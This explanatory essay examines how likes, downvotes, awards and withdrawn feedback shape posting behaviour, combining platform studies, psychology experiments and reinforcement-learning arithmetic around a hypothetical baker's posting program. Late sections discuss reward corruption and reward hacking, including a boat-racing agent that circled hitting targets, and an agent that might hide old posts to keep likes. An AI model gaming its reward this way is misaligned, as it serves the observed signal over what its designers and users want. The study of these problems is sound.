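Varad Deolankar, Jessica Fong and S. Sriram studied downvotes on Reddit, where each user has a public score called karma that rises with upvotes and falls with downvotes. They assumed that people notice a fall from 101 to 99 more than a fall from 102 to 100, because the first digit changes. *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers followed 17,525 users for 61 days. Users were more likely to post again after the more noticeable falls, and tended to post more until their karma had recovered. They also kept commenting in the communities that had downvoted them.

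Luck largely determines whether a two-point loss takes someone past a round number, so bad moods can't easily explain this result. But the method measures the effect of noticing a loss, which may differ from the effect of a downvote on someone who never looks at their karma.

Downvotes also changed how people wrote. When a strongly worded comment fell below zero, its author tended to use milder language when they next raised the topic. The University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* reports that the researchers found no equivalent effect of positive feedback. The study's abstract, reprinted in Lewis's *Selling Advice* (2026), suggests that users were trying to protect their reputations. If so, downvotes punished strong language while making commenting more frequent. The increase in commenting may have been negative reinforcement, if people commented more because doing so had repaired their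 karma in the past.

*Penalty or Reward?* (Shen, Liu and Wang, 2025) found that negative feedback and lost reputation also led Amazon reviewers to write more often and with more effort. In the paper's simulation, removing negative feedback made people 7.85% less likely to write a review in the short term and 2.39% less likely in the long term. *Fewer Reviews but Better Content* (Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) found that when a restaurant review site removed downvotes, the number of reviews fell and their quality rose. But the change affected everyone on the site, including reviewers who had never been downvoted, so it doesn't show that getting a downvote had encouraged anyone.

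On Stack Overflow, downvotes do seem to work as punishment. *Effects of Peer Penalty on Online Community Participation* (Yang, 2020) studied a rule change after which users no longer lost reputation for downvoting a question. Yang estimates that downvotes on people's questions made them less likely to ask or answer again, though those who did return wrote longer posts. Perhaps this is because a programmer with an unpopular question can look for help elsewhere, while someone who has lost a political argument wants to win the next one.

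Averages may also hide opposite effects on different kinds of comment. In *Negative Feedback Fuels Hate Speech*, Ryu and Lee (2025) analysed 25 million comments on South Korean news during the 2022 presidential campaign. After receiving negative feedback, people posted fewer comments without hate speech but more with it, especially if they commented infrequently. If both links are causal, negative feedback punished ordinary comments but reinforced hateful ones.

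These studies mostly leave out people who keep quiet because they expect dislikes. In a survey experiment by Chen and Han, described in The Society Pages, the possibility of dislikes did not deter women from posting an opinion, but the participants only imagined posting it.

### Why a dislike might lead to more posts

The extra posts have at least three possible explanations besides repairing a reputation. One is that people like attention, even when it is hostile. Suppose the baker values any vote at 1, and adds 0.5 if it is approving or subtracts 0.5 if it isn't. A like is then worth 1.5, a dislike 0.5 and silence 0, so a dislike is a small reward. This would explain why ignored authors posted less often in Cheng and colleagues' data, but not why downvoted authors increased their posting more than upvoted ones.

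How rewarding a dislike is as a form of attention should also depend on the site. A commenter in *Research about online communities with upvotes and downvotes*, another LessWrong discussion, notes that some sites leave downvoted comments as visible as any others. If a site hides downvoted comments, their authors get less attention, so downvotes should do less to encourage posting.

A dislike may also provoke a reply without teaching the author anything. If the baker has always argued with people who disagree with her, twelve dislikes are a sign that she has people to argue with. They are an observation, and her policy does not change. The remaining possibility is that the dislikes have no effect on her, and she was going to write more that evening anyway.

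A platform could test these explanations with an experiment on comments that have just received dislikes. It could hide the dislikes from some authors, show them to others but close the discussion to further replies, and show a third group only a neutral notice that people had read the comment. The explanations predict different results:

| Why the author posts more | Dislikes hidden | Dislikes shown, discussion closed | Neutral notice only |
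|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys attention | No increase | Increase elsewhere | Increase |
| Wants to answer critics | No increase | Little increase | No increase |
| Wants to repair a score | No increase | Increase until the score recovers | No increase |
| Was going to post anyway | Increase | Increase elsewhere | Increase |

The first and last explanations differ only when the dislikes are hidden, so the experiment would need all three groups. To show that authors had learned from the dislikes, researchers would also need to find a change that outlasted the argument. Cheng and colleagues looked only at the next three comments, too few to show whether a change lasted that long.

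### How a highlight differs from a like

A post is highlighted when a moderator or editor picks it out or when it wins an award. Highlights are usually much rarer than likes, and they often come from someone with authority. The author may also learn from a highlight which quality the judges valued, and the post tends to get more readers.

Suppose a photography site features a baker's rye loaf and praises the lighting, and she then posts more loaves in the same light. She may have found the praise rewarding, in which case the highlight is a reward in the reinforcement learning sense. She may have had no particular feelings about it but learned that good lighting gets photos featured, in which case it is an observation. Or the feature may have changed her environment by bringing her two thousand followers, whose likes and questions give her more reason to post. Skinner's test, which is whether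 the behavior increases, can't distinguish these cases because she posts more in all three.

### Gold and high scores on Reddit

*Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2025) studied two kinds of positive feedback in 100 Reddit communities between May and September 2020. One was gold, an award that users paid to give each other. The other was a high score, meaning a post's upvotes minus downvotes were in the top quarter for its community that month. Gold was closer to a highlight because it was rare and appeared as an icon above the post, but it came from other users, not an authority.

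The researchers matched each recipient with users of the same community who had similar records but whose posts got no gold, or scored in the bottom half. They then compared how much the two groups changed between the two weeks before the post and the two weeks after it. If highlighted bakers went from 1 post a day to 1.2 while similar bakers went from 1 to 1.1, the estimated effect would be 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 posts a day. The numbers in brackets are effect sizes in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small:

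| Outcome | After gold | After a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Score of later posts | +19.3% (0.16) | +57.1% (0.14) |
| Posts per day | no estimate | +2.2% (0.04) |
| Posts removed by moderators per day | no estimate | −2.6% (−0.02) |
| Difference in content from the rewarded post | no clear change | +0.3% (0.01) |

Lambert and colleagues couldn't estimate gold's effect on how often people posted, because recipients' posting rates were already trending differently from their matches' before the award. Most of gold's other effects disappeared within two weeks.

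The 57% rise in later scores is the most striking result, but users' posts may not have improved that much. Someone who has just had a popular post may have gained followers or found a subject that the community is excited about that month. The effects on users' own behavior were tiny. Their later posts were also slightly less like the successful one, whereas reinforcing a particular kind of post should have made them more like it. But newer users' later posts stayed closer to the successful one than established users' did.

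### Awards given at random

Researchers can rule out differences in quality by giving awards at random. In *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* (2022), Burtch, He and colleagues did this by anonymously giving Reddit's gold to posts by 905 users over two months. *Assessing Peer Award Diversification on Reddit* (2023) adds that the experiment took place in three communities for writers, including two for scary stories. Recipients wrote longer posts and posted more often, especially if they were new, and their later work was more like the work that had won the award. This is good evidence that awards can strengthen a particular kind of behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the writers enjoyed the award or took it as a hint about what readers wanted.

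Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, tested whether the stated reason for an award matters. They selected 2,442 posts and comments on Reddit and gave most of them an award with a short message. The message either praised the writer's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. It came from an account that appeared to belong to a person or from one presented as a bot.

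None of the eight combinations led people to post more over the next 12 hours than a control group did. People who won a bot's lottery posted less, but Oda and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made, so this could be chance. People showed no sign of writing more logically after praise for their logic, or more emotionally after praise for their empathy. This is weak evidence against the idea that awards work because people learn from them what to do more of, since only 545 people wrote enough for the researchers to measure their language.

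However, recipients were more likely to write back to an apparent person than to a bot, and more likely to thank an apparent person who had praised their logic or integrity than one who had drawn their name in a lottery. They had evidently noticed the reasons they were given, even if they didn't change how they wrote.

Oda and colleagues suggest several explanations for the conflict with the earlier experiment. Reddit had since replaced its award system, their awards weren't anonymous, and their groups were smaller. The communities also differed, and an award may mean more to someone writing fiction than to someone giving advice to strangers.

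Awards have also increased contributions on some other sites. Jiang cites a study by Gallus in which symbolic awards made volunteers more likely to keep contributing to Wikipedia. *An (Almost) Free Lunch?* found that a badge on a knowledge-sharing site led people to contribute more for a short time, but that the quality of their contributions fell and stayed lower. That study used matching rather than randomly assigned badges.

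### Editors' picks and featured artists

The *New York Times* Pick is the clearest case of a highlight from an authority. It is a badge that the newspaper's moderators give to the comments they find most interesting or thoughtful. *The Role of New York Times Picks in Comment Quality and Engagement* (Wang and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed more than 13 million comments, of which 2.5% were Picks. After a first Pick, people's next comment tended to be better. The improvement was smaller after later Picks and faded as people went on commenting. New commenters who got a Pick also commented more often.

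The first Pick may have had the largest effect because it gave the most information. Suppose the baker thinks there is a 50% chance that editors like personal stories, and that her story is four times as likely to become a Pick if they do. One Pick raises her belief to 80% and a second raises it to 94%, so the second changes her belief less than half as much as the first. The simple learning rule also predicts a decline, because she comes to expect Picks. A second Pick in a row would have 90% of the first one's effect with a learning rate of 0.1, and half with a rate of 0.5. The decline therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

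People who only saw other commenters' badges also wrote better comments afterwards, though the improvement was smaller. This is better evidence that badges provide information, because these people hadn't received anything themselves. If the badges caused the improvement, they probably did so by showing what a good comment looked like. Psychologists call learning from other people's rewards vicarious reinforcement.

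All of these results are correlations, and they leave out comments that the moderators rejected. Wang and Diakopoulos also measured quality with a program that estimates how likely a comment is to become a Pick, partly from the number of replies and recommendations it received. If a Pick makes other readers notice its author, that author's next comment could score higher without being any better.

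The best evidence on exposure comes from an experiment on Behance, a site where artists share their work. In *Effects of Attention and Recognition on Engagement, Content Creation and Sharing*, Huang and Narayanan (2020) studied artists whose work the site's curators had already judged worth featuring. They featured one project by each artist in a random group and kept the other artists' chosen projects off the featured pages for about two months. The featured artists posted more and followed more people. They also spent more time in the software they used to make their art, so they weren't just publishing old work.

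Huang and Narayanan attribute the whole effect to the extra views and likes from other artists, and none of it to the site's endorsement. But they randomised only the featuring, so their explanation of the effect depends on a statistical model. Because featuring increased both views and likes, they couldn't tell whether the artists were responding to a larger audience or to its approval.

The extra activity faded faster than the extra views and likes. This fits poorly with Lindström and colleagues' model, in which a person who keeps getting more likes should keep posting more often. Huang and Narayanan suggest that the artists got used to the attention. Behance could test whether attention or approval mattered more by featuring artists' work while hiding the new likes from some artists and the new view counts from others.

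## Feedback that is taken back

Suppose a reader likes the baker's post about a rye loaf at noon and takes the like back five minutes later. If the baker's posting program collects its counts at midnight, it never counts the like and has no update to reverse. If it updates at 12:01, it will have learned from a like that no longer exists. A like can also stay in place but turn out to be useless as feedback, because it came from a click farm or from someone whose thumb slipped. A like that the program predicted may also never arrive.

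"Losing a like" can describe several events that call for different responses. An agent has something to correct only if it updated on a like before the reader withdrew it, or before anyone discovered that it was fake or mistaken. If an expected like never arrives, the agent lowers its estimate, but the missing like gives it no reason to doubt its earlier data.

### Three ways to subtract ten likes

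Take the same program, with a learning rate of α = 0.1 and an estimate for bread posts that starts at V = 0. It makes three bread posts and each gets ten likes. After the second update but before the third, the ten people who liked the first post take their likes back. The program could respond in at least three ways:

| Response | Rewards used | V after each post |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the withdrawal | 10, 10, 10 | 1, 1.9, 2.71 |
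| Charge −10 to the third post | 10, 10, 0 | 1, 1.9, 1.71 |
| Recompute without the first likes | 0, 10, 10 | 0, 1, 1.90 |

Subtracting 10 from the third reward to cancel the ten withdrawn likes lowers the estimate too much, because old rewards fade. After n updates, the reward from update k has a weight of α(1 − α)^(n−k), so the withdrawn likes account for only 0.81 of the 2.71. The third reward has a weight of 0.1, so subtracting 10 from it lowers the estimate by 1. To remove exactly 0.81, the program should subtract 8.1. The third reward is then 10 − 8.1 = 1.9, which equals the previous estimate, so the estimate stays at 1.9.

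In general, the right negative reward for withdrawing a reward r is −r(1 − α)^(n−k), which shrinks as the program learns. If the ten people had waited until 20 updates after the first, the right value would have been about −1.2, and −10 would have been eight times too large. A program that keeps a plain average gives every reward the same weight, so −10 is exactly right whenever the withdrawal comes.

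A flat charge can also fall on the wrong post. Suppose the third post was about cake, and the program keeps a separate estimate for cake that also starts at 0. Charging −10 to that post cancels its ten likes, so cake stays at 0 and bread stays at 1.9, when both should be 1. Withdrawing likes from a bread post would then make the program favour bread over cake, much as stray hugs could have taught Cobot to discuss politics.

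Even recomputing requires deciding whether to count the first post as one that earned nothing or to drop it from the record. The two choices give the same answer here only because V started at 0. If V had started at 5, it would be 5.55 after three posts with the first counted as a failure, and 5.95 with the first left out. The post should count as a failure if real readers saw the loaf and decided they didn't like it after all, but it should be left out if the only visitors were bots, because it is then no evidence about bread.

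### What recomputing leaves behind

Recomputing corrects the estimate but doesn't undo the posts and likes that followed from it. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 for cake and 0 for bread, and the program always posts about the subject with the higher estimate, except for one experimental post about bread. Ten fake likes on that post raise bread's estimate to 1, so the program posts about bread twice more and gets ten genuine likes each time. Without the fake likes, bread would have stayed at 0 and the next post would have been about cake.

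After the fraud is discovered, the program recomputes its estimates without the fake likes, which puts bread at 1.9 and leaves cake at 0.5. The estimate for bread is reasonable because it is based on genuine likes. But the program has no data about cake, which it would have tried if not for the fraud. If cake would have earned 20 likes a post, the program still gets ten fewer likes per post because of the fake likes. The two extra bread posts may also have attracted followers who like bread, and their likes are genuine but would not have existed without the fraud.

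Another difficulty is that, in programs that adjust a policy directly, a negative reward of the same size doesn't undo an earlier reward. In the earlier example with a learning rate of 0.01, 120 likes raised the chance of a bread post from 50% to 77%. If the likes turn out to be fake and an engineer gives the same action a reward of −120, the chance falls only to 66%. The rule multiplies each reward by 1 − π(bread), which was 0.5 before the first update and is 0.23 now, so the second step is less than half as large as the first. The engineer could restore a saved copy of the old weights, but the program would then lose everything it had learned since. Retraining that copy on the corrected records would recover some of this, although the fake likes influenced the program's choice of many posts in those records.

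### Whether a withdrawn like was a reward

If a reward is whatever changes the learner, as Turner argues, the fake likes were rewards, and discovering the fraud doesn't change that. Withdrawing them is a new event, which is a negative reward if engineers feed it into an update as a negative number and isn't a reward if it never reaches the program.

In the textbook view, too, taking back a like doesn't change the earlier reward, because a reward is the number the agent received at that step. The designer of the reward function decides how to score the withdrawal. An unlike could count as −1, as 0, or as a correction that shrinks with time, and each choice gives the agent a slightly different task.

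If the agent makes its own rewards, as Singh and colleagues hold, the baker's reward was whatever pleasure her brain produced when she saw the heart. Taking the heart back affects her only if she sees the count drop, and her disappointment may then be larger or smaller than the pleasure was.

Psychologists would judge the likes by their effect on the baker's behaviour. Likes that made her post more were reinforcers, even if bots sent them. Removing the likes could also be a punishment, but it is hard to say which behaviour it would punish, because she may be asleep when it happens.

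On the account that starts from an agent's goals, the effect of taking back a like depends on whether the agent wants to receive likes or to keep them. Suppose one post gets 100 likes and loses 40, while another gets 80 and loses 5. An agent that wants to receive likes prefers the first post, 100 to 80, but one that wants to keep them prefers the second, 75 to 60. The agent that wants to receive likes would also gain from one person repeatedly liking and unliking the same post. The agent that wants to keep them would have a reason to stop people from taking back their likes, perhaps by making old posts hard to find.

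A designer who cares whether likes stay in place could give a reward of 1 for each day that a like remains. With a discount rate of 0.9 per day, a permanent like is worth 10 and one that lasts four days is worth 3.4. When a reader withdraws a like, the rewards stop, and the agent keeps those it has already received. This works well for people who change their minds but less well for fake likes, which keep producing rewards until someone finds them.

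If likes are evidence, the reason a like is withdrawn matters. In the earlier example, one like raised the baker's belief that her new style is good from 50% to 80%, and learning that the like was bought returned it to 50%. If a reader instead tapped "like" by accident, her belief should fall to 20%, because someone looked at the photograph and didn't want to like it. If the reader changed their mind, and readers do so for 5% of the photographs they like when the style is good and 40% when it isn't, her belief should fall to 33%.

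Unlike the program's estimate, beliefs of this kind don't depend on when a like arrived. Three independent likes would take the baker from 50% to 98%, and removing any one of them would bring her back to 94%. This makes the evidence account the most natural one for retractions. It is also the most demanding for the agent, which has to remember what it learned from each like and find out why the like was taken back.

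### Fake likes that nobody exposes

An agent can discount a fake like only if it can tell that the like is fake. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied what happens when it can't. In their model, each state s has a true reward, but the agent sees only

observed reward = C_s(true reward)

where C_s is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. Their examples include a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets over and over. Its observed reward was high, but it lost every race. For the baker's program, a corrupt state might be any post that a click farm has targeted.

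Everitt and colleagues first show that no agent can be guaranteed to do well if corruption can take any form. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, with bread posts showing 1 and cake posts showing 0. These rewards may be accurate, or the corruption may have swapped them, so that bread is truly worth 0 and cake 1. The agent sees the same numbers in both cases, so it behaves the same way, and its true rewards in the two cases add up to 1 per step. The researchers use this to prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy available.

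It would be natural to reply that real corruption is limited. Their second result allows for this. Only a few states are corrupt, the agent can't get trapped, and high rewards are common. They compared an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed reward as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. In the worst case, both lose

1 − 1/n

per step on average, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt and the most an agent can earn is 1. With ten such states, that is 0.9.

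This is a serious problem for the hope that regarding likes as evidence will be enough to keep an agent safe from fake ones. Such an agent still comes to prefer one reading on the meter, and it will go wherever it finds that reading. The result concerns the worst environment of a certain kind, so it doesn't show that the agent usually fails. But de Font-Reaulx's comparison with an optical illusion assumes that the agent has learned the source of the illusion, and here the agent has no way to learn it.

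In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so nothing contradicts a corrupt state that gives a falsely high reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can also observe each state's reward from other vantage points. One is enough if it is known to be safe. Otherwise, the agent needs more than twice as many vantage points as there are corrupt ones. If at most two are corrupt, five are enough, because at least three are correct and they all agree. An occasional careful evaluation by a person could serve as a vantage point, but a thousand more likes might not, because one click farm can control them all.

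A retraction notice works in a similar way. When a platform reports that ten of last week's likes came from a click farm, the program gets information about an old post that the post's like count couldn't provide. The notice can also be wrong, since a rival baker might report honest likes as fake.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers a related case, in which the agent sees no reward unless it investigates. The essay's example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to prevent malaria in Africa. Saving a person can be her goal even if she never sees that person. Standing likes are somewhat similar, because the baker can't tell in June how many of the current likes will remain in July and has to go back and check.

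The essay proves that whenever a reward depends on the observable consequences of a situation, some experiment gives an estimate of it that is right on average. The experiment may be expensive or do damage. In the essay's example, a machine makes paperclips inside a box, and opening the shutter to look at them ruins them. The baker could write to everyone who liked her loaf and ask if they meant it, but she might lose a few likes by asking.

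Some rewards depend on what the agent has observed as well as on the present state of the world. An agent that forgets its history can't estimate these rewards, and may never be able to again. The posting program has this problem if it stores only V = 1.9. That number could have come from two posts with ten likes each or from one post with 19, so without a dated log the program can't work out how much to subtract when the first post loses its likes.

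### Losing points and tokens

In a procedure psychologists call *response cost*, someone loses a reinforcer they already have, such as points or tokens, because of something they did. Of the procedures in psychologists' experiments, this is the closest to a like that disappears.

Okouchi, in *An Irreversible Effect of Response Cost on Human Fixed-Interval Responding*, paid undergraduates for points they earned by touching a circle on a screen or pressing a key. A response earned points only after a fixed interval of 30 to 90 seconds had passed. Okouchi then temporarily deducted points for responding. The students responded less during this period, and they still responded less than they had originally after the deductions ended. In the second experiment, students who never had points deducted showed no such decline.

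This could mean that losses have a lasting effect, but there is a simpler explanation. On a fixed-interval schedule, most responses earn nothing because the interval hasn't ended. A student who slows down to avoid losing points may discover that responding slowly earns just as much, and then has no reason to speed up again. In earlier experiments with point losses, people could return to their old rates, so the effect isn't always permanent.

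Donaldson, DeLeon and colleagues (2014) compared gains with losses more directly, among 12 first-grade pupils. In one condition the pupils could earn tokens, and in the other they could lose them under matching rules. Disruptive behaviour fell in both conditions, but for some pupils it fell more consistently when they could lose tokens. Pupils also generally finished with more tokens in that condition.

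These results suggest that taking something back can change behaviour at least as well as giving it, but they don't transfer easily to unlikes. In both experiments, the loss depended on what the person did, whereas an unlike can arrive weeks after the post, when the baker has done nothing new. Losing a token also doesn't cast doubt on the behaviour that earned it. A pupil who loses a token for shouting has no reason to think that sitting quietly an hour earlier was a mistake. But the baker who discovers that her likes were fake has to reconsider whether anyone wanted the photograph.

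### Learning from feedback that people know is false

People find it hard to ignore feedback even when they know in advance that it is worthless. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026) had 204 people choose repeatedly between pairs of simulated slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. Participants never saw the true result. They heard about it from one of three computerised sources. One source always told the truth, another did so 75% of the time, and the third 50% of the time. The researchers told participants these rates, tested whether they knew them, and paid them according to the true results.

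A source that is right half the time provides no information, so people should have ignored it. Instead, they were about five percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after it reported a win than after it reported a loss. In the researchers' learning model, it had roughly a sixth of the influence of the source that was always right. Participants may not have realized that a source that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, since nobody told them. The effect appeared in only one of the study's two experiments.

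In the same model, a reported win from a source that sometimes lied made people favour the machine they had chosen, while a reported loss had no clear effect. If people treat likes the same way, a baker who knows that many of her likes and dislikes are fake may still learn from the likes and dismiss the dislikes. However, a tendency to repeat choices can produce a similar pattern, and the researchers think it explains part of what they found.

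Those participants knew how far to trust each source before they heard from it. When feedback is retracted, people have already believed it. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, told 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates that they had succeeded or failed at an unfamiliar task. The researchers then explained that they had fixed the results in advance, at random. The participants' views of their own ability still leaned towards the false result. In the second experiment, so did the views of observers who had watched the whole session, including the explanation. An explicit discussion of how first impressions persist after their evidence is discredited generally did remove the participants' mistaken views of themselves.

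People could reasonably keep some of a belief after a correction that doesn't fully convince them. Someone who has just learned that the experimenters lied to her might wonder if they are lying again. *Retractions* (Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, 2025) describes an experiment that avoids this problem. A box holds one "truth ball", which is either blue or yellow, and some "noise balls", half of them blue and half yellow. Participants see the colours of several balls, each drawn at random and then put back, and estimate the chance that the truth ball is blue. They then see either another draw or a retraction, which tells them that a particular earlier draw was a noise ball.

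Suppose the first ball is blue, which moves a participant from 50% to 60%. If the next ball is yellow, the two cancel out and she should return to 50%. If she learns instead that the blue ball was noise, she should also return to 50%, so both messages should move her by the same amount. In the experiment, people moved about half as far after a retraction of this kind as after an equivalent new ball, which in this example would leave her at about 55%.

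Gonçalves and colleagues argue that retractions are harder to think about than new evidence. A yellow ball is by itself evidence about the truth ball, but to use "that one was noise", a person has to recall that ball's colour and work out what she would have believed without it. Their data fit this explanation. People took longer over retractions, and their answers were less accurate and more variable. They did better when the retraction concerned the latest ball, since they could go back to their previous answer. They also responded less to new balls after a retraction.

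None of these experiments used likes, and they measured beliefs and choices rather than posting. Still, they suggest fairly clearly that if the baker learns that 100 of last month's likes were fake, she will probably correct too little, even if she fully believes it. She should correct more accurately if she finds out within minutes, before her next post.

### How platforms undo a like

On most social platforms, tapping the heart a second time removes the like and lowers the count by one. The author usually gets a notification for the like but not for its removal. A baker who reads only her notifications therefore learns from every like she received, including those later removed, while one who looks at her counts learns only from the likes that remain.

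Platforms also delete fake accounts, which may remove the likes from those accounts. If the baker sees only that her total has fallen by 300, she can't tell which posts lost likes and may blame whatever she posted that morning, which is the same mistake as attributing the −10 to the third post. She could attribute the loss more accurately if the platform told her which posts were affected and why. Delaying each notification until the like had lasted an hour and passed a fraud check would work even better, because some likes would then be withdrawn before she had learned anything that needed correcting.

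An unlike can affect a ranking system at different speeds. If the platform deletes the like from the reader's history, her feed can change the next time it loads. A model that has already trained on the like as a label still reflects it until engineers correct the label and retrain the model.

Correcting the label can cause problems too. In Meta's heart data, changing the label of a withdrawn heart from 1 to 0 would put the user who took it back in the same class as the many users who never react to anything. That may be fair if the heart was a slip, but if the user discovered that the answer was wrong, the change discards one of the few clear signs of a bad answer in the dataset. Engineers could keep this information by giving withdrawn hearts a separate label.

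For a chat assistant, correcting the label does not change the reward model or the assistant. Engineers would have to retrain the reward model and then the assistant, and any conversations they had collected in the meantime would still come from users talking to the old assistant. They would not do this for a single heart out of 100,000, but it might be worth doing if a group of users had given thousands of fake ones.

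### A system that checks its old feedback

Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, built a learning system that goes back over feedback without waiting for anyone to withdraw it. Several trainers tell an agent whether its action was the best one available. The system stores their answers for each combination of situation and action, and keeps a trust score for each trainer. When the trainers are as likely to be right as wrong before any evidence comes in, the score is

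trust = (p + 1) / (p + n + 2)

where p and n are the amounts of evidence for and against that trainer. A new trainer starts at 0.5, and one with p = 8 and n = 0 has a score of 0.9. The system never sees the right answers, so its evidence is whether a trainer agreed with the verdict that the system reached from everyone's answers together. This works only if most of the trainers are better than chance.

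Suppose a trainer with a score of 0.9 approves of an action and one with a score of 0.6 disapproves. Once the system has plenty of evidence about both, the chance that the action was right is close to

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.86

so the agent gets a positive reward. The system's confidence is the gap between 0.86 and 0.14, or about 0.71. When the agent next meets the same choice, the system asks trainers again with a probability of 1 minus its confidence, here 29%. If the first trainer's score has meanwhile dropped to 0.6, the two old answers cancel out, the confidence is 0, and the system is certain to ask again. It can therefore start to doubt an old approval because of what the trainer did later, even if the trainer still stands by it.

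Guo and colleagues tested the system on a ten-by-ten grid with cliffs, using five simulated trainers. When the trainers' average reliability was between 55% and 90%, the system learned better routes than a version that never reviewed its feedback. It also did better than a version that asked the trainers after every action and needed about ten times as many answers. Asking after every action didn't help much because new answers were as likely to be wrong as old ones, so they sometimes replaced correct feedback with mistakes. When the trainers' reliability was below 80%, the version without reviews took almost twice as many steps to train, often because one wrong answer had sent the agent into a loop.

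The review changes the reward the agent gets from then on, but it doesn't reverse the updates the agent has already made. Under the simple learning rule with α = 0.1, a mistaken reward of 10 raises an estimate from 0 to 1. If the corrected reward is 0, the agent has to make the same choice seven more times before the estimate falls below 0.5. An agent on a small grid will soon repeat a choice that often, but the baker's program may never post the same photograph twice.
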